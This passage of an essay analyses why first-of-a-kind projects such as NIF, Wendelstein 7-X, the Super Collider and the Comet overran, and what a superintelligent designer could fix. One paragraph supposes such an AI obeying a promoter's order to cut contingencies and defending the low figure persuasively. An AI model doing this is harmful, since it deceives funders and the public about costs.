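Clark, Weber and colleagues (2016), in *Three-dimensional simulations of low foot and high foot implosion experiments*, separated the effects for the same shot. In two-dimensional simulations, the tent alone cut the yield 15-fold, uneven X-rays alone cut it 8-fold and surface roughness alone cut it 5-fold. These factors multiply to 600, but all the two-dimensional flaws combined cut the yield only 30-fold, because a capsule already torn by the tent has less yield left to lose. Analysts face the same difficulty when they divide a cost overrun among overlapping causes.

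The later agreement suggests that the 2012 failure involved no new law of physics, but that doesn't mean the designers could have predicted it. They had the equations for the tent but learned from experiments that it mattered, and they took the drive and part of its unevenness from measurements. A team with unlimited computing power could have found the tent's effect in 2009 by simulating every component in full detail, but it would still have lacked accurate material data.

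The cognitive fault was overconfidence. The field's earlier estimates had been far too low. In 1972 John Nuckolls and colleagues at Livermore suggested that about a kilojoule of laser energy might be enough to break even, a thousandth of the later prediction of 1 MJ. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns* says that combining several models doesn't help if all of them are wrong, and that forecasters should estimate the chance of this. That chance is hard to estimate. In the summer of 2022 the paper itself put the energy needed for ignition at about 5–10 MJ, depending on the model, and NIF achieved ignition that December with 2.05 MJ.

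### The shot of December 2022 and the forecast made before it

Slides by Hurricane, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, list five problems that took a decade of work: instabilities, symmetry, delivering enough energy to the capsule, target quality and very high compression. The laboratory changed the timing of the laser pulse, replaced plastic capsules with diamond ones, put less gas in the hohlraum and made the capsules larger. Manufacturing also mattered, and according to slides from the laboratory, recent capsules had 100 times fewer pits and voids than those made before August 2021.

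On 8 August 2021 a shot produced 1.35 MJ from about 1.9 MJ of laser energy. Three attempts to repeat it that autumn all yielded less. The designers then raised the laser energy to 2.05 MJ and thickened the ablator, and on 5 December 2022 the new design released 3.15 MJ. That was more than 2,000 times the yield of the shot simulated in 2012, which released about 1.2 kJ, judging by its neutron count. The laser energy was less than a third higher than in the strongest fuel-layer shots of the original campaign, which used up to 1.6 MJ.

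A few days before the December shot, a team at the laboratory forecast its outcome by combining simulations, machine learning and past experiments. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) describes the method.

1. They ran about 30,000 simulations of the capsule, varying eight inputs such as the timing and unevenness of the X-rays and the amount of ablator mixed into the fuel.
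2. They trained a neural network to imitate the simulations, because the next step needed about a million evaluations.
3. For the August 2021 shot and each repeat, they searched for the inputs that would reproduce the measured yield, temperature, compression and other results.
4. They combined these into a probability distribution of the flaws to expect from one shot to the next.
5. They adapted the network to the new design with a few dozen extra simulations, then applied the distribution of flaws to it and counted how often the fuel ignited.

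Published accounts of the forecast give different probabilities. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* puts it at 50.2%, compared with 17.3% for the August 2021 design. Kustowski and colleagues put the two figures at 48% and 7%. According to an Imperial College London announcement of a talk by one of the forecasters, the team arrived at about 50% a week before the shot. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) puts the probability at more than 70%.

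Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*, which gives 74%, explains most of the difference. Kelli Humbird, one of the forecasters, said that later changes to the model's physics had raised its figure from 50% to 70%. The forecast made before the shot was therefore about 50%, and the team got the higher figure by applying the improved model after it knew the result.

A single success is weak evidence that the 74% forecast was better than the 50% one, because ignition was only about 1.5 times as likely under the first. The new design did rate well above the old one in the advance forecast, and the yield fell in the upper part of the model's most likely range. Kustowski and colleagues add that later shots with the same laser energy agreed with the predictions.

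The method could not have produced this forecast in 2009 because it depended on the distribution of flaws, which the team learned from shots fired in 2021 with almost the same design. Capsules differed in ways that nobody could fully measure beforehand, and near the threshold small differences changed the yield enormously.

Later shots at the facility produced 3.88 MJ in July 2023 and 8.6 MJ in April 2025. The 2025 shot used 2.08 MJ of laser light, so it produced about four times the energy delivered. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025) credits higher yields to existing tools, so the laser limited yields less than some reviewers had feared in 2012. These energy figures exclude the electricity that runs the laser, which far exceeds the energy the laser delivers.

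### Wendelstein 7-X, late although the physics was right

Wendelstein 7-X, at the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics in Greifswald, Germany, is a stellarator, a fusion machine that confines hot gas, or plasma, in a twisted magnetic field. Fifty superconducting coils with complicated three-dimensional shapes and 20 flat ones create the field. Designers computed the shapes in the 1980s. A small error in the field could let heat escape, so the machine was a severe test of their calculation.

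Measurements in the Wendelstein 7-X stellarator confirmed the calculated shape of its magnetic field. Before the first plasma, physicists sent a beam of electrons along the field lines in the empty vessel and photographed the light where it struck a fluorescent rod, which traced the field's shape. Thomas Sunn Pedersen and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2016 that the field deviated from the intended one by less than one part in 100,000.

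The magnetic field was easier to predict than a NIF implosion for two reasons. The equations that give a magnetic field from an electric current are linear, so a coil slightly out of place causes a slight error that doesn't grow. Engineers could also accurately measure the position of the coils, the input that mattered most, during assembly.

The Wendelstein 7-X stellarator in Greifswald started in December 2015, about nine years later than first planned. The Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics puts its spending at Greifswald from 1997 to 2014 at €1.06 billion, including €370 million for the stellarator itself. The total exceeded the original budget, mainly because a longer development phase doubled staff costs. The project's engineers have described coils whose electrical insulation failed high-voltage tests, and supports that they had to strengthen after more detailed calculations of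 the forces between the magnets.

Neither problem cast doubt on the machine's physics. The forces follow from the same equations as the field, so more thorough analysis before the parts were ordered would have revealed them. The insulation faults came from workmanship and detailed design, and factory tests caught them. The delay came mostly from cognitive and institutional causes, which can make a project overrun even when its central scientific prediction is correct to five decimal places.

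NIF's overruns also came before its first shot. Construction cost about three times the early estimate and finished years late, and in 2000 GAO blamed failures of management and oversight.

Wendelstein 7-X did have a physical surprise once it was running. Its designers had shaped the magnetic field to reduce the heat lost when particles drift out of the plasma, and experiments confirmed that this worked. But turbulence carried away more heat than they had hoped, and in many early experiments the ions stayed at about 1.5 kiloelectronvolts (some 17 million °C) no matter how much heating power the operators added. The equations for this turbulence were known, but nobody designing the machine in the 1980s could have solved them for such a complicated field.

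### The Super Collider's magnets

The Superconducting Super Collider, an American particle accelerator, was to use thousands of superconducting magnets to bend two beams of protons around an 87-kilometre ring in Texas. In the 1986 conceptual design, the main magnets had an aperture (the opening inside the coil) 4 centimetres across. At the end of 1989 the laboratory decided to enlarge it to 5 centimetres.

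The trouble arose while the ring was filling, when protons had to circulate at low energy for most of an hour. At about 3,400 turns a second, some would go round 10 million times. No superconducting magnet has a perfectly uniform field, and each small error deflects the protons slightly. Over millions of turns, these deflections can drive protons into the wall. Designers could calculate a proton's path exactly from known laws, but in 1986 they could do so for only a small fraction of those turns and had to judge the rest from simplified criteria.

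A wider coil reduces the errors near the centre. If workers can place the conductor to within a distance δ, and the coil has radius R, the relative error at a distance r from the centre is roughly

error ≈ (δ ÷ R) × (r ÷ R)^n

where n depends on the pattern of the error. For the pattern that troubled designers most, n is 2. Going from 4 to 5 centimetres then multiplies the error by (4 ÷ 5)³, or about 0.51, so an increase of a quarter in the aperture halves the error.

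The larger coils needed more superconductor and steel, and engineers had to change a magnet that laboratories had already worked on for years. The Department of Energy's estimate for the whole project rose from $5.9 billion in 1989 to about $8.25 billion in 1991, a 40% increase. The larger aperture accounts for only part of the increase, because the redesign also doubled the energy at which protons entered the ring and changed many other items. Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion.

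Calculation and measurement both contributed to the decision. Longer computer runs, which followed protons for many more turns, did much to persuade the laboratory. But their accuracy depended on the magnetic field errors that programmers put into them, and these came from prototype magnets and from the Tevatron, an accelerator near Chicago that had shown how currents trapped in the superconductor distort the field at low energy. The physical laws were already known, but computers and data improved between 1986 and 1989.

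Some accelerator physicists had argued for a larger aperture from the start, but the designers of 1986 chose a small one, partly to hold down the price of the magnets. Although the exact aperture needed was hard to calculate at the time, the designers knew that the margin was uncertain, so the published cost estimate should have included some allowance for a wider magnet.

### The Comet's cabin

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. It flew at more than 10,000 metres, so its cabin had to withstand about twice the pressure difference of earlier airliners. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up in flight near the Italian island of Elba, and on 8 April another broke up near Naples. The two accidents killed 56 people, and the authorities grounded the fleet.

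Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough put a complete Comet in a tank of water and raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights. The cabin burst after 3,057 flights, 1,221 real and the rest simulated. A crack had started near the corner of an opening. The Comet lost near Elba had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the one lost near Naples 900. A court of inquiry under Lord Cohen concluded that metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loading, had caused the break-up near Elba and probably the one near Naples.

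Engineers already knew about fatigue and the effect of holes. August Wöhler had studied fatigue in railway axles in the 1850s and 1860s, and Charles Inglis had shown in 1913 how stress concentrates at the edge of an opening. De Havilland knew about both, but estimated that the stress near the window corners was less than half the strength of the metal. The investigators measured it at about 70%. Engineers of the time could not accurately calculate the stress around rivets in a curved, stiffened panel, but they could have measured it by fitting strain gauges to a cabin on the ground.

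The company had also tested for fatigue, but the result misled it. In 1953 one section of cabin withstood more than 16,000 pressurisations, far more than the aircraft would make in service. But engineers had earlier loaded the same section to twice the working pressure to prove its strength, which slightly stretched the metal at the most highly stressed points. When the load was removed, those points were left in compression, which slowed the growth of cracks. Production aircraft did not get this treatment before entering service, so they were less resistant to fatigue than the test section.

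The fatigue life of this cabin was therefore a physical fact that nobody could have calculated in 1949, when the prototype first flew. However, the tank test could have revealed it before the Comet carried passengers, because the equipment already existed and the test took only weeks. Part of the cause was institutional, since the rules required a cabin to withstand a single high pressure but did not require a test of repeated flights. The belief that a strong enough cabin would also resist fatigue was a cognitive error, but it was widely shared, and the court did not find de Havilland negligent. A redesigned Comet began carrying passengers in October 1958, four and a half years after the grounding.

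### How often only experiment could tell

The four projects had at least nine physical surprises between them. The last column lists the easiest step that would have revealed each one.

| Surprise | Class | What would have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| NIF: X-ray drive weaker than simulated | Unknown inputs | Measurements of the capsule material |
| NIF: ablator mixing into the fuel at lower speeds than predicted | Untested regime, too costly to compute | Full-scale shots |
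| NIF: disturbance from the tent | Too costly to compute | A finer simulation, if anyone had suspected the tent |
| NIF: large differences between repeated shots | Unknown inputs | Full-scale shots |
| Wendelstein 7-X: weak coil insulation | Unknown inputs | Factory tests |
| Wendelstein 7-X: heat loss from turbulence | Too costly to compute | Operating the machine |
| Super Collider: aperture too small | Too costly to compute, unknown inputs | Longer calculations with data from magnets |
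| Comet: stress near the window corners | Unknown inputs | Strain gauges on the ground |
| Comet: short fatigue life | Untested regime | A tank test of an untreated cabin |

Seven of the nine surprises could have been found only by experiment, if any measurement counts as an experiment. Calculation could have revealed the other two, but the Super Collider's designers needed data from existing magnets, and NIF's physicists did not suspect the tent until they had fired full-scale shots. Engineers who say "only experiment could tell" after an overrun usually mean that only the finished machine could have revealed the problem. That is true of three of the nine, or four counting the tent.

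That third is a rough figure. Even if the nine entries were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 65%, and they are not independent, since four come from one facility. Some of the entries also depend on judgement. For example, someone who thinks a half-sized laser would have exposed the mixing at NIF would reclassify that entry as a problem that a cheaper test could have found.

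These cases are not a random sample. Projects become famous when something dramatic happens, and these are famous among people interested in physics. NIF, unlike most first-of-a-kind plants, was built to reach conditions that no laboratory had produced, so including it exaggerates the role of pure physics. Hindsight has the opposite effect, because investigators now know which test would have exposed the Comet's weakness, whereas de Havilland had to choose among hundreds of possible tests. Surprises that engineers found cheaply in a laboratory are missing, because people rarely write the history of a cracked sample that led to a better alloy.

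The three surprises that could be discovered only in the finished machine all appeared after construction had ended. Those at NIF and Wendelstein 7-X reduced performance but do not explain why either took so long to build. Taishan lost a year of output to leaking fuel, and the chemical plants in the RAND sample also lost output after construction. Purely physical causes may therefore account for a smaller share of construction cost overruns than of performance shortfalls. The exceptions are parts that builders must make at full size before installing them, such as ITER's distorted vessel sectors.

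## What a superintelligent designer could remove

A superintelligent designer could reduce a project's overrun, cost or delay, but reducing one would not necessarily reduce the others. The hypothetical plant cost 240 against an estimate of 100. A perfect forecast would have removed the overrun but saved the owner nothing. Preventing the redesign would have saved 80 but still left an overrun. Faster licensing and site work would have saved 90 and opened the plant sooner.

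In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks about the marginal return to intelligence, meaning how much is gained by adding more of it. The gain can be small when something else is in short supply, as when an air force has too few planes for more pilots to help much. He lists five things that could hold back even a very capable AI: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Human constraints correspond to the institutional causes of overruns, and the other four mostly to the physical causes. Cognitive causes are not on the list because better thinking is the remedy for them.

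### Cognitive causes

A superintelligent forecaster should easily avoid optimism bias. For Flamanville 3, it would have started from the construction times of EDF's earlier reactors, which were far longer than the 54 months EDF promised, and then looked for reasons the new reactor might be faster or slower to build.

A superintelligent designer would still be wrong about individual projects. In Knight Columbia's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They think much of the remaining error is irreducible because the events are partly random, and that people are already close to the limit. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* has a rough scale on which random guessing scores −20, an average person 0 and professional forecasters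 35, but nobody knows how far above 35 a forecaster could score.

Forecasts of project costs can probably be improved more than forecasts of elections. The success of RAND's equation suggests that much of the variation between plants is not random, even if the equation is overfitted to its sample. A better forecaster with the records of many companies could find patterns that the equation missed, but could not have predicted an event like the Fukushima accident.

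Unbiased forecasts would not remove the selection effect, because funders would still tend to choose projects whose estimates happened to be too low. The forecaster can correct for this by combining each estimate with the record of similar projects. Suppose plants of one type cost 100 on average, and their true costs vary about as much as the errors in a new estimate. If the estimate for a particular plant is 80, the best forecast is 90, halfway between the two. If funders choose between forecasts corrected in this way, the chosen projects will not, on average, cost more than forecast. But a first-of-a-kind plant has no average for its own type, so the forecaster has to use one from other technologies and may pick an unsuitable one.

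Underestimates are harder to remove when sponsors want a low number, because the problem is then a lack of candour rather than of intelligence. A superintelligent forecaster that followed a promoter's orders could cut the contingency, as some of the estimators in RAND's sample did, and defend the result more persuasively than any consultant. The outcome would depend largely on whether it obeyed such an order and whether the funder had an equally good forecaster. With one, a national government could recalculate the cost of every city's railway from the same data, which would make understatement much harder. Promoters could still withhold data, and a better forecast would change little where the government also prefers the low figure.

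Accurate forecasts save money when they stop an owner from building a plant that is not worth its true cost. They can also make a worthwhile project cheaper. A realistic budget for the Webb telescope would have avoided some of the expense and delay caused by deferring work. In most projects, however, an accurate schedule does not make the work any faster.

A superintelligent forecaster could remove nearly all of the average overrun that comes from bias, if the people who commission and use its forecasts want accurate ones. Individual projects would still miss their budgets, and the projects that went ahead would still take most of the money and construction time they take now.

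### Institutional causes and designs that avoid them

Many institutional delays come from poor preparation. EDF approved Flamanville 3 when its design, which took more than 20 million hours of work in total, was far from complete. Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A million copies at the lower speed could in theory do that design work in two hours. It would take longer in practice, because the layout of a pipe depends on the wall it passes through and on the valve that a supplier offers. But the designer could easily finish the drawings before anyone poured concrete.

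Shirvan's projections for the next AP1000 give an idea of the possible savings. By his figures, inexperienced staff, a new licensing process and the incomplete design together account for up to 26% of Vogtle's cost (65% of a projected 40% saving). The incomplete design alone accounts for less.

Better management on site could save more. In the 1987 federal cost models of American reactors, the cheapest plants cost, before interest, 42% less than the median plant. Luck may explain part of the gap, but human managers seem to have achieved much of the saving, and a superintelligent planner could probably do at least as well. It could have tools and materials in place before workers arrived and keep crews out of each other's way.

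Shorter construction also saves interest. If an owner borrows at 7% and spends 100 evenly over ten years, interest adds about 45 by the time the plant opens. If the same spending takes five years, interest adds about 20.

The designer could also avoid some institutional limits by choosing a different kind of project.

- If welders are scarce, it can automate the work or move it into factories, although factories have to learn too, as the AP1000's modules showed.
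- If approvals are slow, it can use parts that regulators have already accepted, or a site next to an existing plant where the ground, the neighbours and the power lines are familiar.
- If the client wants electricity and doesn't mind how the plant generates it, the designer can propose a technology with a better record, such as solar or wind power. But a client who needs power at night would also have to pay for storage or backup.
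- If the product is easy to ship, it can build in a country where construction is cheaper. This works for fertiliser or synthetic fuel, but a utility in Georgia cannot replace Vogtle with a plant in China.

A plant with very large safety margins might also win approval faster. Amodei similarly thinks many clinical trials are slow because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the COVID vaccines, which worked very well, in nine months. The comparison with power stations is imperfect, since Vogtle's owners still needed a long series of licence amendments despite the AP1000's simpler cooling.

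Other limits remain even when preparation is excellent. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that authority and public legitimacy have to come from an institution, no matter how capable its AI adviser is, and that giving an AI control over an operation does not transfer responsibility for the outcome. In the long dispute over Flamanville's reactor lid, a better designer might have proposed a convincing test in the first month, but the safety authority would still have had to agree. If regulators could not follow the designer's reasoning, they might demand more tests than they do now.

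Getting consent, as Swedish road planners must from landowners, is also a problem of conflicting interests. A designer could find a route with fewer owners or offer a better deal, but it could not make the remaining owners want the road. Its advantage would also shrink if the owners had similar advice. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Cotra, Narayanan doubts that an AI could be good at running companies in general, because success means having an edge over competitors who can use the same AI. A project owner and a contractor arguing over who should pay for a late change could also both use the same AI.

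Lenders also charge more for a first plant because it has no track record, and a designer's confidence in its own drawings would not provide one. Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence* cites American defence procurement as a system that people have had creative ideas for improving for decades. Reform has lacked political will, and it is not obvious that greater intelligence would supply it.

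Narayanan and Kapoor expect such obstacles to slow the effects of AI for decades, as they slowed those of electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, until owners rearranged whole buildings around production lines. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they also write that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI itself, and they think these limits should stay there.

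The opposing view is that intelligence can get around many of these limits. Amodei expects human constraints to be tight at first and loosen later, as AI helps reform procedures or create places with less bureaucracy. AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes claims of slow adoption and strict speed limits. A commenter in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone can be confident that a bottleneck has no way around it when AI could give it more thought than civilisation has given any subject. The history of the electric factory also partly supports this view, because a better reasoner might have thought of the production line much earlier.

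The dispute is partly about which institutional problems come from confusion and which from conflict. Missing drawings, idle crews and late parts harm nearly everyone involved, so a better plan can remove them and the cost and delay they cause. Conflicts over land, safety or money would persist to the extent that people still disagreed after hearing the best available plan. The overrun from these conflicts is still easier to remove than their cost. If a licence predictably takes four years, a forecaster can include that time in the estimate, just as most companies in RAND's sample accounted for new environmental rules in theirs.

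### What existing data can reveal about physical causes

To deal with a physical cause, the designer would have to infer the missing fact from other facts or discover it by experiment. How much it could infer is disputed.

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *That Alien Message* that people greatly underestimate how much a mind can infer from little data. In his story, the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to flicker, sending 4.2 million binary digits at one per second. After years of study, researchers work out that the digits form a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. The next picture arrives ten years later, and by the third they have inferred much of that universe's physics. Yudkowsky claims that by the third frame of a webcam video of a falling apple, a superintelligence would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, though perhaps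 not as its leading hypothesis.

Yudkowsky accepts a theoretical limit on learning from evidence. One bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so ten ideal yes-or-no observations could identify one explanation among about a thousand (2¹⁰ = 1,024). He thinks human science falls far short of this efficiency. A reply, *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, argues that learning probably has stricter limits, because a mind has to build its inferences one after another and can skip steps only by reusing knowledge from elsewhere.

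Yudkowsky mentions another limit that matters more for engineering. An observation provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. DeBardeleben makes a similar point: "An unmade measurement is unavailable to a model." General relativity suits Yudkowsky's argument because a few equations apply everywhere, so an apple and a planet both provide evidence about them. Observations elsewhere provide much less evidence about the carbon in one steel dome. Metallurgists knew that carbon collects unevenly in large ingots, so a clever designer could have suspected the dome at Flamanville in 2006, but it would still have needed a measurement to learn whether that forge's process left too much carbon in the steel.

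Amodei says that particle physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a larger accelerator built sooner. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* contrasts inventing a technology with playing chess, where the rules are simple and both players see the whole board. More computing power can always improve a chess program, but invention depends at least as much on knowledge.

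Still, scientists and engineers often fail to use knowledge that they or their colleagues already have. Amodei points out that biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Engineers had known for decades about the danger of chlorine, which cracked the cooling pipes in ITER's thermal shield. Gunmakers had for decades strengthened barrels by overstretching them, and the same mechanism protected the overloaded section of cabin in de Havilland's fatigue test of the Comet. A designer familiar with both fields might have realised that the test was misleading and asked for another on a cabin that had not been overloaded.

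Given the people and computers of the time, seven of the nine physical surprises described earlier could be found only by some kind of measurement. With modern computers, a superintelligent designer might have reduced that to five by calculating the stress near the Comet's windows and the turbulence in Wendelstein 7-X, since the equations for both were known. The designer would also have had a better chance than NIF's physicists of suspecting the tent. It would still have needed to measure the plastic in NIF's capsules, and it could not have found faulty insulation on a particular coil by reasoning alone.

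Complexity also limits prediction. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they grow tenfold every hour, a forecaster who measures the starting conditions 1,000 times more accurately can predict only three hours further ahead. Amodei therefore expects even a very powerful AI to predict such systems only slightly better than people. But engineers can sometimes reduce the errors instead of predicting them, as NIF's capsule makers did.

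### Faster experiments and the rounds that remain

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare the need for experiments to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback, in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, because the hour in the shop stays the same. They argue that a clever mind can also shorten the time spent on experiments by finding quicker tests, running many unreliable tests in parallel, or combining several questions in one experiment and untangling the results afterwards. They cite space probes as an example, which engineers pack with instruments because they can't easily send another.

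The Human Genome Project is one of the few first-of-a-kind projects to finish under budget. It ended two years early and spent $300 million less than its planned $3 billion, because researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with improved methods. Sequencing DNA means repeating the same small operation an enormous number of times, so a better machine immediately helps with all the remaining work. Reactor builders have fewer chances to use what they learn partway through a project.

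The AP1000's coolant pumps are a more typical engineering problem. Suppose a new pump takes nine months to make and test, and each design has an even chance of working. Engineers who try one design at a time need two rounds on average, or 18 months. If they make four different designs at once, the chance that at least one works is 94% (1 − 0.5⁴). They then need 1.07 rounds on average, or just under ten months, but they build an average of more than four pumps instead of two. A better designer who raised each pump's chance of working to 80% would need an average of 1.25 rounds, or about 11 months, and only 1.25 pumps. Any designer would still need at least one round, which takes nine months.

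Making four pumps helps only if they fail for different reasons. If all four rely on the same wrong assumption about the flow, they will fail together, and the engineers will have paid for four pumps to learn what one would have taught them. DeBardeleben warns of this weakness in research programmes and recommends reserving some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest. Agreement among several AI models is also a weak safeguard if they learned from the same data.

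Estimates of the overall speed-up differ because people disagree about how many rounds of testing must happen in sequence. Amodei thinks AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical that it could achieve 100 years of progress in one, because he thinks experiments and hardware need an "irreducible" number of iterations to reveal what nobody can deduce. He also believes that many of the most important discoveries in biology are independent, so researchers can pursue them in parallel. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) is less optimistic. It argues that parallel tests produce more results but knowledge still accumulates in sequence, even for a superintelligence.

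According to an optimistic estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), even if physical experiments and equipment meant that a century of progress in a decade needed 10,000 times as much cognitive research effort, the expected growth in AI would exceed that by a factor of at least a million. The calculation treats thinking as a substitute for experiments at some fixed rate. This is plausible for a whole economy, where researchers can switch to problems that need fewer tests, but less plausible for a single pump, where a million times more thought cannot replace the last nine months of testing.

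### Small tests and full-size machines

Small experiments are cheap and easy to run in parallel, so a good designer would use them wherever it could. Their results may not hold at full scale because physical effects change with size at different rates. A vessel ten times as wide and tall as a laboratory model holds 1,000 times as much but has only 100 times the wall area. Each litre has a tenth as much wall to lose heat through, so a reaction that stays cool in the laboratory may overheat in the plant.

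Engineers can often correct for such differences. Shipbuilders tow small models through water tanks to measure resistance. A model at 1/25 scale reproduces a ship's waves when it moves at a fifth of the ship's speed, but to reproduce the pattern of friction in the same water, it would have to move 25 times as fast as the ship. No single test can do both, so engineers match the waves and calculate the friction, which they understand well enough to do. They do not seem to understand solids nearly as well, which is probably why the plants that process solids in RAND's sample did so badly.

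Slow damage is also hard to test quickly. Engineers speed up tests of corrosion and ageing by raising the temperature. If a reaction doubles its speed with every 10 °C, a test at 40 °C above the normal temperature runs 16 times as fast and reproduces ten years of ageing in about seven and a half months. The result will be wrong if the extra heat starts a different reaction or does not speed up the process that causes the damage.

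Other experiments are slow because mistakes harm people. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Both improved through repeated trial and correction, but AlphaZero needed a few hours and the cars more than two decades, because developers could not safely put many more cars on the road in each cycle. Narayanan told Cotra that truly convincing simulations would be evidence against his view that the outside world limits the speed of AI. Similarly, in engineering, a simulation that reliably predicted the behaviour of full-size plants would make many of the small ones unnecessary.

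The designer can sometimes avoid scaling up by selling many copies of the unit it has tested. This usually means giving up economies of scale. Chemical engineers often assume that a plant's cost rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6, so ten plants of one-tenth the size cost about 2.5 times as much as one large plant. If every doubling of the number built cut the cost of a unit by 20%, the small plants' average cost per tonne would match the large plant's after about 50 units. A customer who wants only one large plant's worth of output would buy ten units, too few to recover the extra cost.

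DeBardeleben expects automated laboratories, where AI proposes and runs experiments, to help most with standard samples and instruments, and less in fields that depend on large facilities or unique observations. Fusion machines and first-of-a-kind reactors are large facilities, but testing their parts early, as Westinghouse could have done with the AP1000's pumps, would still remove much of the cost of a physical surprise and most of the delay during construction. It may not bring the opening date forward by as much, because the tests take time before construction begins.

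### Margins in place of knowledge

A designer who cannot find out a fact can sometimes choose a design that works without it. The engineer K. Eric Drexler, known for his early work on molecular machines, developed this idea under the name "exploratory engineering". He wanted to know what devices the laws of physics would allow before anyone had the tools to build them. Since he could not test his designs, he calculated with pessimistic assumptions, left wide margins and avoided anything that depended on a precise value he did not know. A successful design shows that a device at least this good is possible, and a later engineer with better data could almost certainly improve on it.

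In ordinary construction, this method uses extra material or lowers performance. If an alloy's strength is between 50 and 100, designing for 50 is safe but may use twice as much metal as necessary. The Super Collider's designers eventually accepted this tradeoff when they chose wider magnets. NIF's laser had about twice the energy needed according to one prediction, but that margin was not enough without ten years of improvements.

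Some projects have no room for large safety margins. A single-stage rocket that burns hydrogen and oxygen can carry only about 12% of its launch mass into orbit, including its tanks and engines. If the tanks and engines make up 8% of the launch mass, 4% is left for cargo. Making them 50% heavier for safety would leave nothing for cargo. A warehouse or a dam built with the same margin would cost more but still work.

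Yudkowsky and Soares describe a related method, in which the designer builds a device that works whichever way an uncertain fact turns out. Their example is the early GPS satellites, which engineers designed to keep time with or without Einstein's correction. This is cheap for a clock but expensive for a reactor vessel. It also becomes harder when the uncertain facts interact. If ten facts have two possible values each and each fact needs a separate fix, the designer can install ten spare parts. If every combination needs a different layout, there are 1,024 layouts to consider.

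Margins also protect only against problems the designer has imagined, or ones the same remedy happens to fix. The Comet's cabin had a generous margin against a single overload but not against repeated flights. A superintelligent designer would imagine more kinds of failure than people do, but it could not be sure its list was complete.

Where margins are affordable, they can prevent a physical overrun and the delay from a redesign, but they make the plant more expensive from the outset. If the designer had used a stronger, more expensive component to avoid redesigning the hypothetical plant, the saving would have been 80 minus the component's price after the same slow licensing and site work had multiplied it. If that price had been above 50 before the multiplication, the redesign would have been cheaper.

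Designers with better knowledge are also tempted to reduce their margins. In the 1930s a more accurate theory of suspension bridges showed that long decks could be much lighter and shallower. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, which opened in July 1940, had girders only 2.4 metres deep on a span of 853 metres. Four months later it twisted apart in a moderate gale. The theory was right about the loads it covered, but heavier bridges had also been resisting a wind effect that the bridge's designers did not consider.

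A superintelligent designer's clients could use its abilities in the same way. In the earlier example of a plant with five new steps, each with a 90% chance of working, the plant worked 59% of the time. If better design raised each step's chance to 98%, the plant would work 90% of the time. But a company willing to accept the old odds could attempt 26 new steps at once, and its plants would fail as often as before.

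## Tests that could separate the causes

How much a superintelligent designer could save depends on how many of a project's problems were foreseeable when the owner approved it. Researchers could measure this with a forecasting test, starting with today's best human and AI forecasters and repeating it as better systems appear.

### The forecasting test, step by step

1. An independent organiser collects the documents that existed when the owner approved the project, including drawings, site surveys, contracts, early test reports and the official estimate.
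2. The forecaster reads only these documents and records a forecast of the final cost and the opening date, with a range for each, and a probability for every fault on a fixed list.
3. The organiser releases records of licensing, suppliers and contracts, and the forecaster updates the forecast.
4. The organiser releases data from component tests and start-up, and the forecaster updates it again.
5. When the plant is running, the organiser scores each version against the outcome, the official estimate and a reference class forecast.

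The part of the overrun that the forecaster predicts at step 2 counts as cognitive, because the owner's team had the same documents, and the part it predicts only after step 4 counts as physical. A better forecast at step 3 suggests institutional causes, but a licensing delay that the forecaster already predicts at step 2 is a cognitive cause of the overrun and an institutional cause of the cost.

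The hypothetical plant was estimated at 100, but the best forecast from the approval documents was 200, because half of all comparable plants needed a redesign. The forecast rises to 240 if tests show that the plant needs a redesign and falls to 160 if they show that it doesn't. These adjustments cancel out over many plants, so physical causes seem to explain none of the average overrun.

The same is true of any well-calibrated forecaster, because one who expected test data to raise the forecast would have raised it already. The organiser should therefore compare the size of the errors. The official estimate of 100 is too low by 60 for one kind of plant and by 140 for the other, so its average squared error is 11,600. The forecast of 200 is off by 40 for both kinds, so its average squared error is 1,600. After the tests, the error is zero. Careful reading therefore removes 86% of the squared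 error, and test data remove the other 14%.

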